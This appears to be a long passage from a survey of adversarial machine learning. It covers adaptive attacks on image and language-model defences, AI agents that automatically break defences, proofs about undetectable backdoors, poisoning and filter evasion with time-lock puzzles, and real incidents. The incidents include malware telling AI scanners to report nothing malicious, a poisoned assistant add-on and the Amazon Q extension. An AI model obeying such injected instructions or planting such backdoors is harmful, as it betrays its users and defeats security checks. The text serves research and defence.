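$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*_y is the correct label's score, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Scores of 1,000, 800 and 500 give the same result. The loss is positive when the network gives a wrong answer.

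AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes, one using the usual loss and the other the new loss. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking has stopped the others.

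Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models on fixed collections of images with fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run their own search for each input. These rules exclude most defences that merely mask gradients, but also randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness.

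AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defences that follow the rules. One such defence, designed to mask gradients, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5 percent, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4 percent. Tramèr and colleagues also broke this defence. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks do. The maintainers of RobustBench also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

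A public, fixed test also lets developers adjust a defence until it passes. A high rank applies only to small changes within the budget, so it is weak evidence of how well a classifier would read road signs with stickers on them. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has neglected these lessons. Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections, or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

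Nasr and colleagues selected 12 published defences, which relied on special prompts, extra training, detectors or hidden test signals. For each defence, they adapted the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks came from automated searches and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

In their original tests, most of the 12 defences stopped almost every attack. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker but was not always necessary. Against one defence, an automated search with no information about it succeeded 76 percent of the time, and a search that used its published description succeeded 95 percent of the time.

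People were better attackers than the programs. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one human participant succeeded in every one. Image classifiers are very different, because a simple program usually finds better attacks on them than any person could. A developer therefore can't rely on an equivalent of AutoAttack to find the worst case for a chatbot.

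The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence scores. The results therefore show that the original claims were much too strong, but they do not measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They did not test CaMeL or similar designs.

### Are language models too vague to test?

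In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more pessimistically that adversarial machine learning for language models is not making progress. They think its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with images, which researchers have not solved either.

Defences against jailbreaks are harder to test than defences for image classifiers, where the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and succeeds if the label is wrong. In a jailbreak, the attacker may type anything and succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Some definitions might count an attack as successful when the model repeats a harmful passage that the user has just supplied, although the answer reveals nothing new.

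Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and attackers can fool it too. It can also favour particular defences. If a developer filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the filter will remove the answers that the judge would have counted as harmful, and both will miss the same ones. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score even though some harmful answers still get through.

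It is also hard to test whether a defended model is still useful. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless, and no single accuracy figure covers everything people want from a chatbot. Companies also change their commercial models without announcing it, so another researcher may be unable to repeat a test a month later.

One reply to Rando and colleagues is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, so it should expect greater difficulty. They partly accept this, and suggest that researchers say whether a paper demonstrates a real danger or studies a precise problem to improve understanding. Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

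Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. How much this distinction matters depends on the harm. Making an attack take a week instead of a minute helps against most spammers, but much less if a single success would be disastrous.

Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Prompt injection often has a clear test, because a program can check whether an agent sent the file or deleted the message. Their criticism also covers only defences that try to make a model behave well or recognise bad text. In a system like CaMeL, ordinary software enforces explicit rules, so researchers can at least state what the system should prevent. "No progress" therefore seems too strong for prompt injection, even if it is close to the truth for jailbreaks.

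### Using AI to break defences

Adaptive testing takes skilled people a lot of time, which is one reason so many weak defences get published. AI systems could greatly reduce the time people spend on it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can defeat defences. The agent gets a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat it. The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers and ended up with 51 working implementations of defences for image classifiers. Most of the code they tried would no longer run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

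The best agent in the first version broke 21 percent of the real defences. In the version published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent, and that several agents together broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of the course exercises. The gap between the real defences and the exercises suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. These models are now several generations old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

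*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly invented and tested new attack algorithms. The best one succeeded against an open safety model from OpenAI on up to 80 percent of the harmful requests kept aside for testing, while more than 30 existing algorithms succeeded on at most 50 percent. Some of the new algorithms also worked against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own careful analysis. They were probably right about fixed programs like AutoAttack, but an agent that reads a defence's paper, forms a theory about the weak point and writes new code is doing the analysis they had in mind. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. However, an agent's failure to break a defence, like a person's, would not prove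 that the defence works.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates prompt injection by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the injected text to get past the defence, using a small number of attempts. The researchers tested ten defences based on prompts, filters or the design of the whole system. Some still gave protection, especially those that relied on system design. This supports the approach behind CaMeL, though the small number of attempts makes this a weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues ran.

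Attacks in *AutoDojo* succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. A vague request gives the assistant little basis for separating the attacker's instructions from the task. A benchmark of precise requests would therefore make a defence look better than it is.

### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Testing can show that a particular defence fails. Several mathematical results concern what any defence could achieve, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

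Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard models do. Bunzel finds that this gap is smaller for the newest adversarially trained models but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection with 100 classes.

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial dataset. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with probability *p*. Many weak features are mostly noise, but the average of each is shifted slightly towards the label, by an amount η. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but together they identify the label almost perfectly.

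Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η. This is enough to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time and a classifier is right 99 percent. The classifier can then be wrong in at most a fifth of the cases where the strong feature is wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 95 percent of cases by flipping the weak features, and the classifier then gets at most 19 percent right. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95 percent with or without the attack, as long as the attacker's budget is too small to change that feature.

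The proof assumes that the attacker can make one class look like the other in everything but the strong feature. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied that real images don't fit this assumption. They proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than *r*. It gives each input the label of the nearest genuine example, which works because after a change smaller than *r*, the original is still closer than anything from another class.

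They then measured the distances in common image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so altering both images could bring them only 0.063 closer. This suggests that the images themselves don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

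The two theorems are compatible because they concern different kinds of data, but researchers disagree about which kind real images resemble. Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the collections, and a cat outside CIFAR-10 might look more like a dog than any cat in it does. The small human test by Bartoldson and colleagues supports this possibility, since the original labels no longer fitted some of the attacked images. Some trade-off may be unavoidable for those images.

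Even where a perfect classifier exists, it may be impossible to find. The nearest-example rule would need a list of every possible genuine image, but current training methods use only a sample. The gap in today's models probably comes mostly from limited data and imperfect training, so it can shrink further.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Detection looks easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. In work published in 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that it isn't much easier in principle. Given a detector that reliably handles changes of size ε, one can build a classifier that is similarly robust to changes of size ε/2:

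1. Take the input, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Give the input the label of the one that the search found.

The search will succeed because the unaltered original is within range and the detector normally accepts genuine inputs. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, since the alteration and the search each change the input by at most ε/2. The detector is robust to all changes of that size, so an accepted input must have the right label.

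The argument works for any measure of distance, but the search it requires would take too long for anyone to build a real classifier this way. It doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. It is useful for checking claims. If someone says they can detect nearly all attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, they are implying that a nearly perfect classifier exists for a budget of 4. That would be far better than any known classifier, so it is more likely that their test is flawed. Tramèr found that the claims for most of the published detectors he examined had a similar implication.

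### Backdoors that nobody can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that it can be impossible for a company that buys a model to check it for backdoors.

In one construction, the attacker adds to a model a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If small details of the input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference, but someone who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

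Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the parameters and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, in which part of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses those numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look random.

The paper claims that detecting these backdoors is impossible "under standard cryptographic assumptions", meaning that no efficient method exists if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Vassilev and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call the backdoors information-theoretically undetectable, which would mean that not even unlimited computing power could reveal them. Someone with unlimited computing power could forge the signatures. The difference matters little to a company checking a model today, but the guarantee would disappear if somebody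 found a fast way to solve those problems.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an attacker could build a backdoored classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. A defender may not need to find the backdoor, though, because randomised smoothing still works on such a classifier if the trigger is a small enough change to the input.

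A more recent proof limits what attackers can do by poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule *V* reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If *S* is the set of labelled examples, Train(*S*) is the finished model and *B* checks whether the backdoor fires on an input *x*, then

$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

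is itself a method for learning the trigger rule. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that responds to almost the same triggers. So if training can teach a model the rule, the defender can learn it too, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

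This proof doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' result, because their attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. The proof also assumes that the defender already has many inputs correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, and getting these is usually the hardest part. A mail provider could easily work out the "zorvex" rule from enough messages marked as containing the trigger, but it would have no such messages if it had never heard of "zorvex". The proof therefore shows that someone with enough marked examples can learn a poisoned model's trigger rule, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a backdoor by inspecting the model.

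### Filters weaker than the model

Developers often use a small model that needs little compute to check requests before they reach a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents a proof that, for some language models, no such filter can work.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a fixed amount of computing time to solve and can't be solved much faster by using many processors at once. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that the large model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish the result from a harmless prompt. Filtering the model's answers is similarly difficult in some settings.

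The result assumes that such puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. It shows that some models have this weakness, but does not estimate how often a real chatbot would solve such a puzzle and then answer the request. It also does not rule out defences that use as much computation as the model or examine what happens inside it. A filter that uses little computation can still stop many ordinary attacks, but a developer can't expect it to stop every attack on a much more capable model.

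## Do the categories fit the attacks that happen in practice?

Most recorded attacks on learning systems fit one of NIST's categories, but the attackers have mostly used simpler methods than the ones researchers study. The categories fit less well for recent incidents involving assistants and agents, in which the attacker has often exploited ordinary software rather than a model.

### Phishing pages and a commercial detector

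Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, so security teams haven't prioritised defending against the attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no incident in which anybody had used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector it was running for customers.

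Phishing pages imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares a picture of each page with pages from brands such as PayPal. The detector treats a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a brand's page but isn't one, and lets the page through if it bears little resemblance. It queues pages in between for human analysts.

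According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about. That would be about 2 percent, but the figure is doubtful. In slides for their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. They say that most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and that they then looked at a small subset of the rest. The 100 may therefore be a sample size rather than a count of all the adversarial pages.

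The finding about methods doesn't depend on the count. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation. This is evasion in NIST's sense, but it is closer to misspelling "winner" in a spam email than to calculating the changes that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

Calling these pages adversarial also means guessing at intent, since a logo may be blurred only because somebody copied a small image. Draganovic and colleagues found that most of the phishing pages in their detector's queue were poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. A detector's mistake does much less harm if the person viewing the page notices something wrong, but both kinds of page fall under NIST's evasion category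 because it concerns only the model's output.

#### Why simple methods are enough

Researchers usually attack a model on its own, while a real attacker has to get past a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block attacks that depend on sending many messages, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block, or whether machine learning was involved. In Lowd and Meek's attack, the spammer learns something from every message.

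An attacker's time also costs money. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, but researchers mostly measure an attacker's effort in queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave any cost in money.

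Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already made a similar criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds the plausible explanation that attackers can't see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and outsiders can't normally query one.

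### Masks, wigs and hijacked cameras

The company ID.me checks people's identities by comparing their faces with their documents. In the second half of 2020 it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The figure doesn't show how often the checks failed, but some attempts did succeed. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

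*ATLAS* (2026), the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a larger case. Two people in China got past the facial recognition on a Shanghai tax system by hijacking the camera feed. They used their access to send invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million.

Vassilev and colleagues list the ID.me attempts as real-world evasion. Their glossary entry fits less well, because it requires an attack to exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A good mask might also fool a human clerk on a video call, so it may not exploit anything specific to machine learning. With a hijacked camera, the face model may have worked correctly on the video it received, and the weakness was that the video didn't come from a live person. The broader definition in Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu's book fits better, since wearing a mask is clearly an attempt to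 manipulate the system.

### Poisoning systems that keep learning

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to send it abusive tweets, Tay began producing similar abuse, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first real-world poisoning attack. They also mention that attackers sent millions of emails around the same time to poison Gmail's spam filter.

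Tay and the filter kept training on material from the public, so the attackers could send a lot of it and didn't need carefully computed examples. In experiments, researchers usually poison the training data before a model's release, but these attackers acted on systems already in use. NIST's training and deployment stages overlap in systems that keep training while in use.

Tay is also hard to place by goal. Producing abuse is an integrity violation, but other users also lost access to the chatbot, which is a loss of availability. Integrity fits better because Vassilev and colleagues give priority to what the attacker was trying to achieve, and 4chan's users wanted Tay to produce abuse. Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay was a consequence, which Tabassi and colleagues would have recorded separately in the 2019 draft.

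The evidence is weaker for the VirusTotal case. VirusTotal is a service where people submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. According to MITRE, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which is malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Somebody had used a program to make many variants of one file. The variants' code was 74 to 98 percent similar, and they all had the same creation time. Some wouldn't run but were still classified as that ransomware.

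Vassilev and colleagues say the purpose was to cause misclassification. That is a reasonable inference, because a file that doesn't run is no use for extorting money. But nobody has identified the attacker, and neither account gives a measured loss of accuracy for a detector trained on the files. The case is good evidence that somebody tried to poison a shared data source, but much weaker evidence that the attempt worked.

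### Assistants and agents

MITRE's more recent cases show how different the attacks on language models and agents can be.

In June 2025, the security company Check Point found an unfinished piece of malware that contained instructions for any language model examining it to report nothing malicious. The instructions didn't work on the models Check Point tested. This was an attempt at indirect prompt injection and also an attempt to evade a detector.

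A month later, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to add code to an Amazon Q extension, which connects Amazon's AI assistant to a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an agent on the user's computer and instruct it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version on 17 July and replaced it by 25 July. The company said the attacker's code didn't run because it contained an error.

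It isn't clear that this was an attack on a model. The attacker broke into the software supply chain and gave an agent a destructive task directly, much as someone with a stolen password might type a command. A model that perfectly distinguished its user's instructions from untrusted text might still have obeyed, because the attacker's instructions would have arrived as its starting task. NIST's supply chain heading doesn't fit the attack either, because the only class the index lists there is model poisoning, and the attacker didn't alter Amazon's model.

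The language model mattered even less in an incident from September 2025. Somebody impersonating Postmark, a service for sending email, published a tool that let agents use the service. The first versions were harmless. Once the tool had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impersonator released a version with a line of code that secretly copied every email to their own address. An agent could choose the right action and write the right message and still leak it, and the same line would have worked in a program with no AI.

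#### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency's history. According to Binance's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' money.

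In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert says Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack. The other steps, fake recruiters and tampered downloads, didn't depend on AI and also work against companies that don't use it. Binance's response was also conventional. It rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*.

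Whether the theft involved adversarial machine learning depends on how the attackers used the AI tools. If they planted text containing instructions that the tools read and followed, this was indirect prompt injection. If they logged in as an employee and entered instructions directly, the tools worked as designed, but for an unauthorised user. EconoTimes reports that the tools helped the attackers, which fits either possibility. Even if the attackers used prompt injection, attributing the whole $6.3 billion loss to it would be misleading, because the theft also depended on the other steps.

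### Which definitions cover these cases?

The table applies the five NIST definitions to seven of the cases.

| Case | Reznik | Vorobeychik | Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | NCCoE, 2020 | NCCoE, later page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped or blurred phishing pages | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Masks and wigs at ID.me | yes | yes | doubtful | yes | yes |
| Tay | yes | yes | yes | if the users were malicious | yes |
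| VirusTotal | probably | probably | probably | probably | probably |
| Software with a message for AI detectors | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon Q extension | unclear | no | no | no | yes, if read literally |
| Postmark tool | unclear | no | no | no | no |

The definitions mostly agree about attacks on detectors and on systems that learn from the public. The phishing pages and VirusTotal cases count as attacks only if somebody altered the material on purpose, which depends on the evidence rather than on how the definitions are worded.

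The definitions differ on the Amazon Q extension. The one on NCCoE's later page is broad enough to cover simply giving an agent a harmful order. Whether the Reznik definition covers the case is unclear, for the same reason as with the stolen password.

Excluding the last two cases seems right for a definition of the research field, since a more robust model wouldn't have prevented either. But that definition would be a poor guide to what an agent's security team should work on, because the team has to protect the extension, the tools and the passwords as well as the model, and an attacker will choose whichever is easiest to attack.

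### How MITRE sorts attacks

MITRE designed ATLAS for people with that job. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step of an operation. Of the 16 tactics in the 2026 version, all but "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging" have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. MITRE therefore treats an attack on an AI system largely as a normal intrusion with some additional steps, while NIST tries to separate the two.

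| ATLAS tactic | What it covers | Nearest part of NIST's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Access | Getting access to a model, from queries to full knowledge | The attacker's capabilities and knowledge |
| AI Attack Staging | Training a substitute model, poisoning the target, preparing altered inputs | Poisoning, and preparation for evasion |
| Defense Evasion | Avoiding detection by security software that uses AI | Evasion, but only of security software |
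| Exfiltration | Stealing a model or information about the system | Privacy compromise, if the thief exploits the model |
| Impact | Disrupting, manipulating or destroying AI systems and data | Availability and integrity violations |
| Credential Access | Stealing account names and passwords | None, because NIST leaves it to traditional cybersecurity |

The word "evasion" could confuse someone who uses both schemes. Putting a sticker on a stop sign is evasion for NIST, but it isn't "Defense Evasion" in ATLAS, because a road-sign classifier isn't security software.

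NIST and ATLAS also divide attacks differently. In 2019, researchers built a copy of the model behind Proofpoint's email protection and used it to write malicious emails that the real system let through. In NIST's scheme, this attack combines model extraction with black-box evasion. ATLAS records it as one case with a sequence of steps, which is more useful to a defender who wants to interrupt the attack early.

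#### Demonstrations and real attacks

ATLAS labels each case study either an "incident" or an "exercise", meaning a test or demonstration. Eleven of the first 16 case studies are exercises. The five incidents are Tay, VirusTotal, the Shanghai tax fraud, an exposed code store at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and a malicious package that impersonated a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The last two were failures of ordinary security, so somebody tried to mislead a learning system in only three of the five incidents.

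MITRE's labels are sometimes debatable. It counts Clearview's case as an incident, although an outside researcher discovered the weakness. In January 2026, a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded it, and a hidden instruction had made their assistants contact the researcher's server. MITRE calls this an exercise because the researcher only wanted to warn people, but the users hadn't agreed to take part.

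MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique, using three levels defined in its *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one in a real attack. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) announced a filter that lets users sort techniques by these ratings. This would have answered some of the complaints from Apruzzese and colleagues, because a security team can now start with what attackers have already done. But one real attack is enough for the top rating, so that rating doesn't show how common a technique is.

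In some ATLAS incidents, AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target. In one, malicious software called LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands for stealing files from Ukrainian computers. Nobody tried to mislead the model. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK has also added techniques that focus on AI or use it, along with a campaign in which AI helped attackers break into Mexican government systems. Anyone counting "AI attacks" from these catalogues needs to separate attacks on models from attacks that use them.

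#### Other lists and the law

OWASP, a software security organisation, lists "Unbounded Consumption" as the tenth entry in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. MITRE cites this entry in its advice to limit the computing time, tool use and spending that one request can cause. The risk resembles NIST's energy-latency attacks, but NIST's index has that class only for predictive AI, so an attack that traps an agent in a resource-heavy loop comes under prompt injection instead.

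Categories have more serious consequences when they appear in legislation. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report sets no legal standard, but Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The first three match NIST's terms, and "confidentiality" avoids the confusion caused by using "privacy" for the theft of a model. Tay fits under data poisoning and the altered phishing pages under adversarial examples. Prompt injection is harder to place. An email with hidden instructions could count as an adversarial example, although the model may have read the text correctly and then followed the attacker's instructions. The Postmark tool fits none of the four, unless "confidentiality attack" covers any theft of data through software connected to an AI system.

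### What organisations know and do

Surveys suggest that many organisations were poorly prepared, but the available figures predate the wide use of agents. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) mentions a survey in which almost 90 percent of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. One practitioner replied "Why do so?" when Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked in 2022 whether practitioners secured their machine-learning systems.

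That reply can be reasonable, since a company that loses money to stolen passwords every month may be right to fix that problem first. But the reply would not justify giving an agent access to private files without any protection against injected instructions.

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger system. According to slides for the talk, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), they recruited 271 people who worked with AI in 2023. They asked, for example, where the data came from and who had access to the model, then compared the answers with the threat models in research papers. Such questions are more useful than asking people whether they feel prepared, because an attack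 that requires the model's parameters is a serious concern only if an outsider could get them.

### What incident records cannot show

Incident records include only the attacks that somebody noticed, understood and reported, so they favour visible ones, such as the attack that led Tay to post abusive tweets. An attacker using membership inference sends ordinary-looking queries and may leave no sign of the attack. A shortage of recorded privacy attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. A backdoor that nobody has triggered wouldn't appear in the records either.

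Investigators also sometimes cannot tell how an attacker produced an input. If a malicious file gets past a detector, they may have the file but not the program that made it. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of attacks using gradients, but they accept that some may have happened without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could identify such attacks.

The records also leave out the totals needed to calculate how common attacks are. The 80,000 attempts at ID.me would represent a much higher rate if the company had checked 100,000 people than if it had checked 50 million. Even with that total, we wouldn't know how many impostors got through unnoticed. Counts from different years are also hard to compare, because a rise could come from more attacks, more systems to attack or better reporting.

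Past incidents are also a poor guide to attacks that are becoming easier to carry out. In 2022, a criminal needed specialist skills to optimise an attack but none to blur a logo. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said at the time that the main expense was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than the optimisation itself. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, as *Claudini* and *AutoAdvExBench* show for research code, so criminals may start using methods that were not worth the trouble when Apruzzese and colleagues looked for them.
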